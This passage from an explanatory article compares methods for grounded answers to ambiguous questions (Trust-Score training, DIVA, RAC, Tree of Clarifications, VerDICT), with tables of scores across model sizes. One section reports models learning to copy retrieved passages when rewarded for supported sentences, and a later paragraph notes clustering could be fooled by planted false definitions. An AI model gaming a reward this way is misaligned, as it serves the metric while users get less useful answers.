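| 3B | 46.9 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 78.6 |
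| 7B | 62.9 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 83.6 |

Training narrowed the gap between the smallest and the largest model from 40 points to 13.5. The trained 3B model scored higher than the prompted 7B model, while the trained 0.5B and 1.5B models scored lower. Most of the remaining gap comes from citations. After training, the 0.5B and 7B models differed by about five points in correct answers and in refusals, but by 31 points in citation quality. Small models seem to learn when to answer more easily than how to support each sentence with a source.

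Some of the training questions came from ASQA itself, which could inflate the trained models' scores. On ExpertQA, whose questions are not in Trust-Align, the gap between the 0.5B and 7B models still shrank from 25 points to 14.

Meta's models show no such pattern. With a prompt that told them to decline when the passages lacked an answer, Llama 3.2 1B answered 60% of the ASQA questions, while Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B answered fewer than 2%. Their Trust-Scores of 32.3, 28.0 and 39.4 mainly reflect how they responded to that instruction. After training, the 8B model scored no higher than the 3B model (69.2 against 70.1).

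Song and colleagues also estimated how much the models relied on memory by measuring the share of a response that matched the annotators' answers but did not appear in the passages. This roughly measures how often interpretations are sensible but ungrounded. The share was 12.7% for GPT-4 and 13.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 9.7% for GPT-3.5 and 8.7% for the trained Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 answered 87% of the questions although the passages could answer only 64%, which explains some of the difference. Even so, the result suggests that a stronger model is not automatically better grounded. GPT-4's overall Trust-Score of 69.7 was almost the same as that of the trained Llama 3 8B.

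### Newer models on the same questions

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, used Trust-Score on Qwen3, a later generation of the same family. They trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes those that earn the most reward more likely. They rewarded correct answers, supporting citations and appropriate refusals.

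This training widened the gap between sizes. Before it, the standard 4B and 8B models scored almost the same at deciding when to answer, at 42.5 and 42.0. Afterwards the 8B model scored 66.7, while the 4B model fell to 40.4. Overall, the 8B model scored 68.8 and the 4B model 55.5. When Sim and colleagues used the Trust-Align examples instead, the overall scores were much closer, at 68.4 and 64.9, possibly because a small model learns more from being shown good answers than from rewards for answers it rarely produces.

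Trust-Score has also drawn criticism for judging an answer against the retrieved passages as a whole. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) proposes checking each claim separately and making the expected response depend on how the passages disagree. The kind of disagreement matters for ambiguous questions, where two passages may give different answers because they are about different things.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison of model sizes on ASQA. It starts from a weakness that ALCE's designers had already noticed, which is that an answer consisting of the top retrieved passage and a citation to it has a citation recall of 99.4. Pham and colleagues show that models learn to copy passages in this way if training rewards them for the share of supported sentences. In one experiment, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9% for Qwen3.5 9B, while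 the copied part of its answers grew from 38.8% to 72.8%. The answers also shrank from an average of 74 words to 14 and contained far fewer of the annotators' short answers.

Pham and colleagues therefore count errors only in sentences that the model wrote itself. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that appear verbatim in the retrieved passages. A judge model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, checks the remaining sentences against those passages. A missing citation no longer counts as an error, which removes the problem that distorted the LLaMA scores in ALCE.

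| Model | Unsupported share of self-written sentences, ASQA | After training by Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 6.0% |

In both families, the smaller model made over 1.6 times as many errors as the larger one and also did worse on all four of the other datasets. This is the most consistent evidence in this line of work for an effect of size, but it covers only two pairs of models, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

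The training in the last column gives credit only for sentences that the model wrote itself, that have support, and that say more than the question does. It helped every model, but each small model still made more errors than its larger relative did before training. Other training methods lowered Qwen3.5 4B's error rate to as little as 3.2%, below that of the untrained 9B model. The method that reached 3.2% also raised the share of questions the 4B model declined from about 5% to about 44%, on average across the five datasets.

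Size matters less across families. Qwen3.5 4B made fewer errors than Llama 3.1 8B, an older model with twice as many parameters.

None of these experiments tests frontier models on sentences they wrote themselves. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, suggests that the pattern Song and colleagues saw in GPT-4 persists. Frontier models generally produced text closer to the reference answers, but the study attributes this advantage to their memory rather than to the retrieved passages.

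## Interpretations written before any passage is read: the DIVA system

In the experiments described so far, models received passages before writing an answer. In a diversify-then-verify pipeline, the model first lists interpretations from memory. This is the first main cause of ungrounded interpretations, because the model can't check whether the passages support an interpretation before writing it.

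Lee and colleagues' main example of such a pipeline is DIVA (diversify-verify-adapt), which In and colleagues built in 2024. A single search often misses some of the interpretations a corpus can support, and DIVA is a reasonable response to that problem.

### What a single search misses

Before they built DIVA, In and colleagues ran an ordinary RAG system on ASQA and sorted the questions by how many of the annotated answers appeared in the retrieved passages. The passages covered every interpretation for 34.6% of the questions, some for about half, and none for 15.7%. Answers were much worse when coverage was partial or absent. When it was absent, a closed-book model did notably better than a model that received the passages.

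That last comparison favors the closed-book model because the passages in this group, by definition, contain none of the annotated answers. A model that answers only from them can hardly score, while a closed-book model scores whenever it remembers an annotated answer. The passages probably do some harm as well. Gao and colleagues read through ChatGPT's answers and found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the model and made its answers less correct.

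In and colleagues concluded that a system should search more widely, and that it should ignore the passages altogether if they are bad enough.

### Reading first: RAC and Tree of Clarifications

Kim and colleagues had already tried to widen the search in 2023, but they still retrieved passages before generating interpretations. Their basic method, retrieval-augmented clarification (RAC), does this in one pass. It sends the question to two search systems, one of them Bing, and collects over 200 Wikipedia passages. A ranking model picks the best five. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) then receives these passages and five worked examples, and writes all the interpretations it can find, each with a short answer.

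One question was "Who played the weasley brothers in harry potter?" The passages included pages on the twins Fred and George Weasley, on James and Oliver Phelps, who played them, and on Chris Rankin, who played Percy. GPT-3 wrote two interpretations about the twins, which differed only in wording, and one about Percy. The passages supported all three, but GPT-3 left out Ron, the best-known brother, probably because none of the five passages was about the actor who played him. In a sample of 100 ASQA questions, the top ten passages covered 64.2% of the annotated answers and the top hundred covered 80.1%, so a model given only five will miss some.

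Tree of Clarifications repeats RAC to find more interpretations. It treats each interpretation as a new question, ranks the passages again for that question, and prompts the model to split it further. For example, "What country has the most medals in Olympic history?" can be split by type of medal and then by summer or winter Games. The process stops when the tree has ten valid interpretations, when it reaches a maximum depth, or when the model fails to split a question three times in a row. The whole process takes fewer than 20 calls to the model per question.

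Repeated splitting also creates bad interpretations, because the method tries to split questions that are already clear. Given a question about when Toronto hosted baseball's All-Star Game in 1991, the model produced one interpretation about the date and another about who won. To catch such cases, a pruning step follows in which the model is given an interpretation's answer and a passage, and judges whether the answer could be correct for the original question. On ASQA, removing duplicates and then pruning cut the number of interpretations from 12,838 to 4,239. The remaining answers were much closer to the annotators' answers, with an F1 of 59.3 instead of 40.9.

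This pruning tests whether an answer is correct, not whether the passage supports it. For example, Kim and colleagues list as a mistake a case where the model rejected 5 November 2017 as the American release date of an episode of the cartoon *Dragon Ball Super*. The passage they print doesn't contain that date, so the rejection would be correct under a test of grounding. The system can also restore pruned interpretations if too few are left.

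GPT-3 scored 25.0 closed-book on Disambig-F1, which measures how many annotated interpretations an answer resolves. It scored 31.1 with RAC, 32.4 with the tree, and 33.7 with the tree and pruning. Most of the gain came from the first set of passages.

### DIVA step by step

DIVA is designed to match the coverage of Tree of Clarifications without its repeated rounds. The model first guesses the interpretations, and the system then searches for all of them.

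The example for DIVA is the same Weasley question. The model first identifies which part of the question is ambiguous and why. Here, "the Weasley brothers" is ambiguous because it could mean Ron, Percy or another brother. Before seeing any passages, the model uses this diagnosis to write what In and colleagues call pseudo-interpretations, such as "Who played Ron Weasley in Harry Potter?" and the same question about Percy. Ron, whom RAC missed, now comes first, since any model trained on text about Harry Potter has almost certainly seen his name.

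The system then runs one search for each pseudo-interpretation. According to Lee and colleagues, who reproduced the original settings, each search returns five passages and the system keeps the best five overall. With three pseudo-interpretations, it has to choose from up to 15. It does so by average similarity:

score(p) = (1/|Q̂|) · Σ sim(q̂, p), summed over every q̂ in Q̂

Q̂ is the set of pseudo-interpretations, q̂ is one of them, and sim measures how close the vectors of q̂ and passage *p* are. In and colleagues reason that a passage returned through a search error will be unlike all the pseudo-interpretations, and one returned for a bad pseudo-interpretation will be unlike most of them, so both should get a low average similarity.

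This works well for the Weasleys, because a page about the films' cast is close to every question on the list. The meanings of "HP" have much less in common. Suppose the data sheet on engines has a similarity of 0.9 to the horsepower question and 0.1 to the questions about Hewlett-Packard and Harry Potter. Its average is 0.37, so a vague page with a similarity of 0.4 to all three would rank above it without answering any of them. If Harry Potter had not been on the list, the data sheet would have averaged 0.50 and ranked above the vague page. A single ungrounded interpretation can therefore push out a passage that supports a good one.

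After pruning, a language model grades the remaining passages as useful if they cover all the pseudo-interpretations, partly useful if they cover some, and useless if they cover none. If the passages are useful or partly useful, the model answers from them. Otherwise, it ignores them and answers from what it learned in training.

The accuracy of the grade depends on the model's list of interpretations. If a company's files contain two meanings of "HP" and the model also lists Harry Potter, passages that explain both meanings still count as only partly useful. This error is harmless, since the system answers from the passages either way. A missing interpretation is harder to notice. If the model doesn't list "high pressure", the system doesn't search or check for it, and the passages can get the top grade without covering it.

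The user may never see the pseudo-interpretations, because DIVA writes its final answer separately, and a good model may drop the Harry Potter one at that stage. Lee and colleagues object that by then the bad interpretation has already required an extra search and an extra check, and brought in passages that compete with the relevant ones. They also had a judge model assess lists written this way, before any verification. It found support for only about half of the interpretations, whether Llama 3.1 8B (53%), Llama 3.3 70B (46%) or GPT-4o (51%) wrote them. The July 2026 version of their paper repeats the criticism.

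### DIVA's scores with four models

In and colleagues tested DIVA with two sizes of Llama 3 and two OpenAI models. The table gives Disambig-F1 on ASQA. "Plain retrieval" means the model answered from the passages returned by a single search.

| Model | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | DIVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.6 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.4 | 40.0 | 41.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
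| GPT-4 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 42.0 |

In and colleagues published these results in April 2025, and all four models are now several generations old. The two Llama models come from the same release, so they allow a cleaner comparison of sizes than the pair that Lee and colleagues used. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the other two models.

Between Llama 3 8B and 70B, the closed-book score rises by 10.8 points, but the score with plain retrieval rises by only 4.6. Much of the larger model's advantage is recalled knowledge, and passages can supply a good part of that. With passages, the 8B model comes within a point of the 70B model's closed-book score. The older results that Kim and colleagues collected look similar. T5-large, with less than a billion parameters, scored 7.4 closed-book and 26.4 with a search system, slightly above GPT-3's closed-book score of 25.0, though T5-large was trained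 on ASQA and GPT-3 saw only a few examples.

Retrieved passages help less as models get stronger. Plain retrieval adds 9.8 points for Llama 3 8B and 1.1 points for GPT-4. But DIVA's advantage over plain retrieval grows, from 0.3 points for Llama 3 8B, which is too little to mean much, to 2.4 points for GPT-4.

DIVA also scored higher than Tree of Clarifications, an iterative method, while running about twice as fast and costing 1.8 times less. Most of the saving comes from guessing all the interpretations at once, though checking the passages adds back some of the cost.

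The scores in this table don't measure grounding, because Disambig-F1 also gives credit for answers from memory. GPT-4's closed-book score, for example, is 92% of its score with DIVA. A model could therefore score higher while offering more ungrounded interpretations.

### Why verification needs a stronger model

In and colleagues found that the choice of language model matters more for verifying the passages than for writing the interpretations. This makes sense because a model needs only common knowledge to list the Weasley brothers, and the later steps can make up for a poor guess. Verification requires the model to read several passages and decide whether they answer a specific question or merely mention the same people. Verification errors also directly affect the answer. If the model wrongly grades the passages as useless, the system discards good evidence, and if it grades too generously,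 the system answers from passages that don't help.

Lee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they reproduced the pipeline. Their 8B and 70B Llama models gave such unreliable verdicts on long inputs that performance suffered severely. They therefore used GPT-4o for verification in every test, even when a smaller model wrote the interpretations and answers. This means their diversify-then-verify results for Llama 3.1 8B depend partly on GPT-4o, and running the whole pipeline on the 8B model would probably give worse results.

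Small models seem able to write the list of interpretations that DIVA needs, but removing the unsupported ones takes a stronger model. DIVA also makes verification harder than necessary by checking each interpretation against all the remaining passages at once. With three interpretations and five passages, the verifier processes 15 passages' worth of text for one question.

### The dispute over falling back on memory

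DIVA's most contested feature is that, as a last resort, it answers from memory when the passages are useless. The argument for this is that it improves accuracy, because irrelevant passages can only distract the model, and the model often remembers the answers to questions about public facts.

Gao and colleagues' results give this some support. On ASQA, ChatGPT was nearly as accurate without passages as with them, and on the other two datasets in their benchmark it was more accurate without them. Without passages, it scored 32.9, compared with 20.8 with them, on questions that ask for a list, such as the films of a particular actor. On "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, it scored 18.6 without passages and 12.0 with them.

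The same experiment shows that the fallback leaves fewer statements supported by passages. Gao and colleagues attached passages to the closed-book answers afterwards, but these supported few of the statements, on ASQA and on the two other datasets. On the list questions, they fully supported 10.0% of statements, compared with 20.5% when ChatGPT had written from passages. On the Reddit questions, the figures were 15.5% and 51.1%. Many of the closed-book answers were correct but did not resemble any passage the search had found, so a reader would have had nothing to check them against.

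Song and colleagues reject the fallback for systems that are supposed to answer from documents. They think such a system should decline when the passages are insufficient, and they class any other response as a hallucination, even if it is true. They also complain that string match rewards answers from memory, and this applies to the fallback. If the passages contain one of three annotated answers, a model that uses only the passages can score at most 1/3, while a model that also uses its memory can score 1. For questions where DIVA falls back on memory, the most a model could score from the passages alone should be close to zero. Declining scores zero, so under string match the fallback scores higher whenever the model remembers any of the annotated answers.

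The two sides disagree more about what the system is for than about the evidence. Song and colleagues accept that in many applications people expect a model to use its own knowledge and to improve its answer with documents. For someone asking about the Weasley brothers, a correct answer without a source is better than none. Falling back on the model's own knowledge is much harder to defend when the question is about private files, because what the model learned from public text may be irrelevant.

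It can even hide an answer that the files contain. Suppose a company uses "HP" only for an internal programme called Horizon Project. The model has no information about the programme, so it lists Hewlett-Packard, horsepower and Harry Potter. The searches may well return the project's pages, since "HP" appears in them often, but those pages cover none of the three listed meanings. DIVA would grade them useless, discard them and answer from memory. The employee would get an account of Hewlett-Packard, even though the search had found the page that explains Horizon Project.

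## Interpretations drawn from one passage at a time: the VerDICT method

A system that reads the company's files before it writes interpretations can find Horizon Project even if the model's training data never mentioned it. It is also unlikely to propose Harry Potter, since nothing in the files suggests it. But a second main cause of ungrounded interpretations remains, which is that a passage can be about the right subject without answering the question.

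Lee and colleagues designed VerDICT (Verified Diversification with Consolidation) to deal with both causes. The model reads each retrieved passage separately and writes an interpretation only if that passage contains an answer to it.

### Relevant passages that cannot answer

A list of Hewlett-Packard printers and laptops mentions HP in almost every line, so it ranks high in a search for "What is HP?". A model can easily tell which HP the list refers to, so it may write the interpretation "What is the company Hewlett-Packard?", answer it from memory and cite the list, even though the list doesn't contain the answer.

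Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such passages mislead a model. They gave it a question and one passage that did not contain the answer, and told it to abstain if the passage was no help. The distracting effect of passage *p* on question *q* is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(no response | q, p)

The tests covered seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The accompanying passage, written by another language model, mentioned a wrong film as a popular misconception. The passage's distracting effect was 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. This example shows that the gap between model sizes can be wide, but one example can't establish a trend.

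A better search system can make this problem worse. Among passages without the answer, higher-ranked ones were more distracting, and adding a second model to rerank the results raised the average distracting effect of such passages in the top five. Passages that pass two rounds of ranking also tend to look relevant to the model that writes the answer. VerDICT's search also includes a reranking step, so the passages without the answer that reach the model are likely to be distracting.

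### "What is HP?" step by step

VerDICT first has a language model rewrite the question as a looser search query, so that the results cover more meanings. For example, "What is HP?" might become "HP meaning or abbreviation", though Lee and colleagues don't give the wording of the instruction given to the model. The system then searches once and keeps the top 20 passages.

Lee and colleagues chose 20 because GPT-4o's grounded F1 was almost as high as with 100. That comparison may hide some losses, because a reading the search misses may drop off the reference list for grounded recall instead of counting against the system.

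Next, the model receives the original question with one passage at a time. It must return either a single interpretation with its answer or "null". The prompt requires the interpretation to be a real reading of the original question, to make sense without the passage, and to state the time if the answer depends on it. The passage must contain everything needed for the answer, and the model may not add prior knowledge. If a passage is relevant but incomplete, the model should return "null", as it should for the list of printers and laptops.

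The table shows what happens to 20 imaginary passages in this step and in the clustering that follows. The model makes two mistakes, one on a product list and one on an email.

| Passages | What the model returns | After clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 5 supplier profiles that introduce Hewlett-Packard | 5 pairs about the company | One cluster, from which the system keeps one pair |
| 4 lists of Hewlett-Packard products | 3 nulls and 1 mistaken pair about the company | The mistaken pair joins the company cluster |
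| 4 engine manuals that explain horsepower | 4 pairs about horsepower | One cluster, from which the system keeps one pair |
| 1 glossary entry for "high pressure" | 1 pair about high pressure | Dropped as an outlier |
| 6 invoices and emails that mention HP | 5 nulls and 1 pair about an account manager | Dropped as an outlier |

To cluster the 12 pairs, the system joins each interpretation to its answer and turns the result into a vector. The HDBSCAN algorithm then groups vectors that lie close together and leaves out isolated ones. It doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

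From each cluster *C*, the system keeps the medoid, which is the pair most similar to all the others. It gives every pair (q*, y*) in the cluster a score:

score(q*, y*) = Σ sim(f(q̂; ŷ), f(q*; y*)), summed over every (q̂, ŷ) in C

Here ŷ is the answer to the interpretation q̂, *f* turns the two into a vector, and sim measures how close two vectors are, as in DIVA's pruning step. Suppose a cluster has three pairs, A, B and C. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.8, and B and C 0.6. Leaving out each pair's similarity to itself, A scores 1.7, B 1.5 and C 1.4, so the system keeps A. Because the model wrote A from a source passage, the system can cite that passage.

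The employee would see two interpretations, the company and horsepower, each with an answer and a citation.

### Does a single passage help weaker models?

A weak model should do better with a short input because there is less distracting text. When the model reads 20 passages together, it has to find the question's possible interpretations, match each one to its evidence and ignore the rest. With a single passage, it only has to decide whether that passage answers some interpretation of the question.

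Amiraz and colleagues provide some support for this. They gave models a passage containing the answer, either alone or next to a highly distracting one. The distracting passage lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 71.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 80.6% to 73.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 81.1% to 75.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports that a model can answer correctly from each passage alone and still answer wrongly when it reads them together.

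The model reads each passage in a separate call, so a product list can't worsen the answer it draws from a supplier profile. But the model may still write a bad interpretation when it reads the product list.

Other evidence suggests that weaker models may not benefit most. *CORG* (Lee, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2025) compares the two ways of reading on an extended version of AmbigDocs, the collection of questions about different things that share a name. GPT-4 wrote the added passages, some of which repeat or contradict the originals. The table gives Disambig-F1, which measures how many interpretations an answer resolves.

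| Model | All passages together | One passage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.7 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.6 | 22.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 28.8 |
| ChatGPT | 19.2 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 32.1 |

Reading passages one at a time helped six of the eight models. In both Llama families, the largest model gained the most. The two smaller Llama 2 models did worse, although they found more of the correct answers. Llama 2 7B's recall of answers rose from 51.4% to 66.9%, but its recall of the details that distinguish one interpretation from another rose only from 39.5% to 41.6%.

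Lee, Dernoncourt and colleagues suspect that a model omits these details because it isn't shown the alternatives. One of their questions is which country hosted the 2019 World Ice Hockey Championships. Slovakia hosted the main tournament and Canada the junior one. A model given only the passage about the junior tournament may answer "Canada" without specifying the junior event.

VerDICT may be less affected by this because it explicitly prompts the model for an unambiguous interpretation. The *CORG* experiment also leaves out half of VerDICT's task, because every passage was relevant, so the models never had to return "null".

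Small models can struggle even when the search is perfect. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models on questions they could answer correctly from memory. When the models were given passages guaranteed to contain the answer, the share of exactly correct responses fell by 41.6 percentage points for a 7B model and by 57.0 for a 1.5B model. For models below 7B, the loss was not significantly different with ordinary search results. The presence of added text seemed to matter more than its quality, and shortening the input would not fully solve the problem.

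### What clustering removes and what it leaves in

Clustering removes repetition. Without it, the employee in the example would see the question about Hewlett-Packard six times. Clustering also removes isolated mistakes, such as the interpretation about an account manager. Lee and colleagues reason that an interpretation is more trustworthy if several passages lead to it.

The same rule can remove good interpretations. HDBSCAN needs at least two points to form a cluster, so the high-pressure reading disappears even though the glossary fully supports it. If only one memo explained Horizon Project, VerDICT could find the right interpretation and then discard it. This may not matter much on Wikipedia, where popular subjects appear on many pages, but a company's files may well contain only one document that defines an internal abbreviation.

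Clustering can't remove an error that the model repeats across similar passages. If the model had made the same mistake on all four product lists, the four mistaken pairs would have looked like strong agreement. One of them could have been chosen as the medoid, and the system would then have cited a product list for the definition of HP.

Agreement is good evidence only if the errors are largely independent, which is probably not the case. Amiraz and colleagues found that the same passages tended to distract all seven models, and concluded that how distracting a passage is depends mostly on the passage itself. Similar passages are therefore likely to mislead a model in similar ways.

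Lee and colleagues tested different clustering settings with Llama 3.3 70B. The last column follows from their precision and recall.

| Setting | Interpretations per question | Grounded precision | Grounded recall | Grounded F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3.70 | 81.50 | 58.04 | 67.8 |
| Fewer clusters | 2.41 | 82.40 | 50.72 | 62.8 |
| Vectors from interpretations only, without answers | 3.65 | 78.21 | 57.27 | 66.1 |

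Forming fewer clusters hardly improved precision and lowered recall by over seven points, so most of the interpretations it removed were probably good. Including the answers in the vectors helped slightly, which makes sense for questions such as when the first Harry Potter film came out, where the interpretations have similar wording but different dates as answers.

Lee and colleagues take the small effect of leaving out the answers as a sign that most interpretations were already reliable before clustering. They did not test VerDICT without clustering, so clustering's contribution to the overall result is unknown. They also did not separately remove the looser query or the option to return "null".

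### Searches and model calls

A diversify-then-verify pipeline runs one search for each interpretation, while VerDICT runs one per question. Model calls are harder to compare. The counts in the table are for three interpretations and five passages per search, as in Lee and colleagues' reproduction of DIVA. They exclude the calls that write the first list, loosen the query or compose a final answer.

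| | Diversify-then-verify without pruning | DIVA, which prunes to five passages | VerDICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Calls that check passages | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Passages per call | up to 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Passages processed in total | up to 45 | 15 | 20 |

VerDICT makes more calls than either pipeline, and in this example it processes slightly more text than DIVA. With more than four interpretations it would process less, because its total stays at 20 while DIVA's grows by five with each interpretation. VerDICT also repeats its instructions in every call.

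Its clearer advantage is speed, because the 20 calls are short and can run in parallel. The version Lee and colleagues published in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026 emphasizes this parallelism more. The original cost comparison shows only how fast the number and length of calls grow, with no measured times or prices.

### Grounded F1 on ASQA

Lee and colleagues tested VerDICT on ASQA's development questions. They compared it with DIVA, with DIVA's list of interpretations before verification, and with RAC, which gives the model all the passages at once.

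| Grounded F1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVA | 14.84 | 48.00 | 41.79 |
| DIVA without verification | 48.23 | 49.03 | 50.59 |
| RAC | 28.89 | 60.75 | 51.10 |
| VerDICT | 57.94 | 67.80 | 70.82 |

VerDICT scored highest with every model. Its scores were 20%, 12% and 39% higher than the best other method in each column, or about 10, 7 and 20 points. The percentages give the average gain of 23% that Lee and colleagues report, which is the same in the published version.

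DIVA's verification step lowered grounded F1 with all three models because it removed too many interpretations. With Llama 3.1 8B, it left only 1.36 interpretations per question, and grounded recall fell from 44.43 to 8.14.

The comparison with RAC is the best evidence on the effect of reading passages separately, because both methods used the same looser query and the same number of passages. VerDICT's lead was 29 points with the 8B model, 7 with the 70B model and 20 with GPT-4o. The lead was largest with the weakest model, but it did not shrink steadily as models got stronger. RAC may also have been at a disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues designed it for five passages and here it received 20.

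With VerDICT, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than GPT-4o with any of the other methods. For this task, how a system presents its passages can matter more than which model it uses. VerDICT's score still rose with stronger models, almost entirely because grounded precision improved, while grounded recall stayed between 54.77 and 58.04.

VerDICT still missed most of the interpretations on the annotators' list. It covered only about 37% of them with each model, while DIVA's unverified lists covered between 40% and 47%, and RAC covered 45% with the 70B model. VerDICT offered between 3.16 and 3.78 interpretations per question, close to the human average of 3.36, and Lee and colleagues describe this as human-level diversity. Some of the interpretations it missed may have had no support in the retrieved passages, in which case VerDICT was right to leave them out. Others were probably lost because the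 search missed them, only one passage supported them, or the prompt allows just one interpretation per passage. For example, a glossary entry that defined HP as both horsepower and high pressure could produce only one of the two.

### Untested conditions and use in a product

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider cases where the search system or the language model performs extremely poorly, or where someone deliberately interferes with either. Clustering could be vulnerable to deliberate interference, because a person who uploaded several copies of a false definition would create the agreement that VerDICT treats as a sign of reliability. Lee and colleagues also leave for future work a system that adjusts the breadth of its search to the quality of the results.

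The research comes from Snowflake, with co-authors at Seoul National University and the University of Houston. Snowflake uses VerDICT in its Cortex Agents API and has released the code. In the paper's demonstration, a user types "rental cars" into a tool that searches made-up insurance documents. The tool replies that the query is too vague and suggests more specific questions that the documents can answer. The paper's scores, though, all come from ASQA and Wikipedia, not from a company's files.

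Some of Snowflake's marketing figures are more favorable than the paper's. Snowflake (2025) states in *Inside Snowflake Intelligence* that the method improved groundedness by a factor of 1.8 over "baseline approaches" with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. The paper's precision figures give that ratio only if the baseline is DIVA without its verification step. Compared with the complete DIVA pipeline, the improvement is a factor of about 1.2 with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.3 with GPT-4o.

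## Error rates from Llama 8B to GPT-4o

VerDICT's grounded precision rose with stronger models, which may be better at recognizing that a passage can't answer the question or may read useful passages more accurately. To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues analyzed VerDICT's mistakes with each of the three models. They found that errors from ungrounded interpretations with GPT-4o were less than a sixth of their level with Llama 3.1 8B.

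### Two kinds of mistake

For each passage, VerDICT's model either writes an interpretation with an answer or returns "null". In the error analysis, a judge model decided whether each interpretation was relevant to the original question and could be answered from its passage.

Some interpretations passed both tests, such as "What is the company Hewlett-Packard?" when it came from a supplier profile, so only their answers could be wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered 92% of these interpretations correctly, Llama 3.3 70B 98% and GPT-4o 99%.

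When an interpretation failed either test, the model should have returned "null". The Hewlett-Packard question is one of these cases if it came from a list of printers. Lee and colleagues attribute the wrong answers in these cases to ungrounded interpretations. Such errors were less than half as frequent with the 70B model as with the 8B model, and less than a sixth as frequent with GPT-4o.

This group is slightly broader than ungrounded interpretations because it also includes questions that a passage can answer but that aren't interpretations of the original question. An example is a question about the 2018 World Cup when the user asked about 2022. Grounded precision counts these questions as successes.

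### How common the errors were

A ratio doesn't show how often a user would encounter such an error, but we can estimate this from grounded precision. Subtracting grounded precision from 100 gives the percentage of interpretations that the judge found ungrounded. Multiplying that percentage by the number of interpretations per question gives the number of ungrounded interpretations per question. The last three columns of the table come from this calculation and do not appear in the paper.

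| VerDICT with | Grounded precision | Interpretations per question | Ungrounded share | Ungrounded per question | Supported per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.51 | 3.78 | 38.5% | 1.45 | 2.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.50 | 3.70 | 18.5% | 0.68 | 3.02 |
| GPT-4o | 92.82 | 3.16 | 7.2% | 0.23 | 2.93 |

In 100 ambiguous questions, a user would see about 145 ungrounded interpretations from the 8B model, 68 from the 70B model and 23 from GPT-4o.

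"Less than a sixth" fits the number of ungrounded interpretations but not their share. From Llama 8B to GPT-4o, the number fell by a factor of 6.4 and the share by a factor of 5.4, because GPT-4o wrote 16% fewer interpretations. The error analysis may also differ from these estimates because it uses a broader category or because it covers interpretations that clustering later removed. Lee and colleagues don't specify whether they analyzed the output before or after clustering.

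The numbers per question are also approximate because Lee and colleagues define grounded precision for each question separately. Multiplying two averages gives the exact number only if precision is unrelated to how many interpretations the model writes. If precision is lower when the model writes more interpretations, the true numbers are higher.

GPT-4o gave 0.46 fewer ungrounded interpretations per question than the 70B model, but only 0.08 fewer supported ones. It also gave more supported interpretations than the 8B model. Writing less therefore does not explain why GPT-4o made fewer errors.

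### The same models in other pipelines

Lee and colleagues ran the same three models in other pipelines, where the ungrounded share did not fall steadily. The last two columns are again calculated from their figures.

| Pipeline and model | Grounded precision | Interpretations per question | Ungrounded share | Ungrounded per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Written without passages** | | | | |
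| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.75 | 2.26 | 47.3% | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.25 | 3.68 | 53.8% | 1.98 |
| GPT-4o | 51.35 | 3.07 | 48.7% | 1.49 |
| **DIVA, with verification** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.72 | 1.36 | 16.3% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.89 | 2.06 | 30.1% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 72.34 | 1.73 | 27.7% | 0.48 |
| **RAC, all passages at once** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.27 | 0.93 | 15.7% | 0.15 |
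| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.71 | 3.78 | 23.3% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 84.79 | 2.12 | 15.2% | 0.32 |

Without passages, about half of each model's interpretations were ungrounded. This is unsurprising, since a larger model has no more information about which meanings of "HP" appear in a company's files. The 70B model wrote 1.42 more interpretations per question than the 8B model, and ungrounded interpretations made up nearly two-thirds of that increase.

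These shares may be too high for all three models, because the judge saw only passages retrieved for the original question. If that search missed the Wikipedia page for a rare but valid meaning, the judge would count the meaning as ungrounded. Stronger models probably learned more such meanings in training, so the test could understate their advantage.

With DIVA, the 8B model had the lowest share of ungrounded interpretations and the 70B model had the highest. GPT-4o did the verification in all three cases, so the rows differ only in which model wrote the interpretations and answers. The 8B model's share was low partly because it listed few interpretations.

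RAC's results have the same problem. The 8B model's ungrounded share was almost as low as GPT-4o's, but it gave fewer than one interpretation per question, though every question has at least two. GPT-4o had a lower ungrounded share than the 70B model, but it wrote 44% fewer interpretations and had lower grounded recall (36.57 against 50.29).

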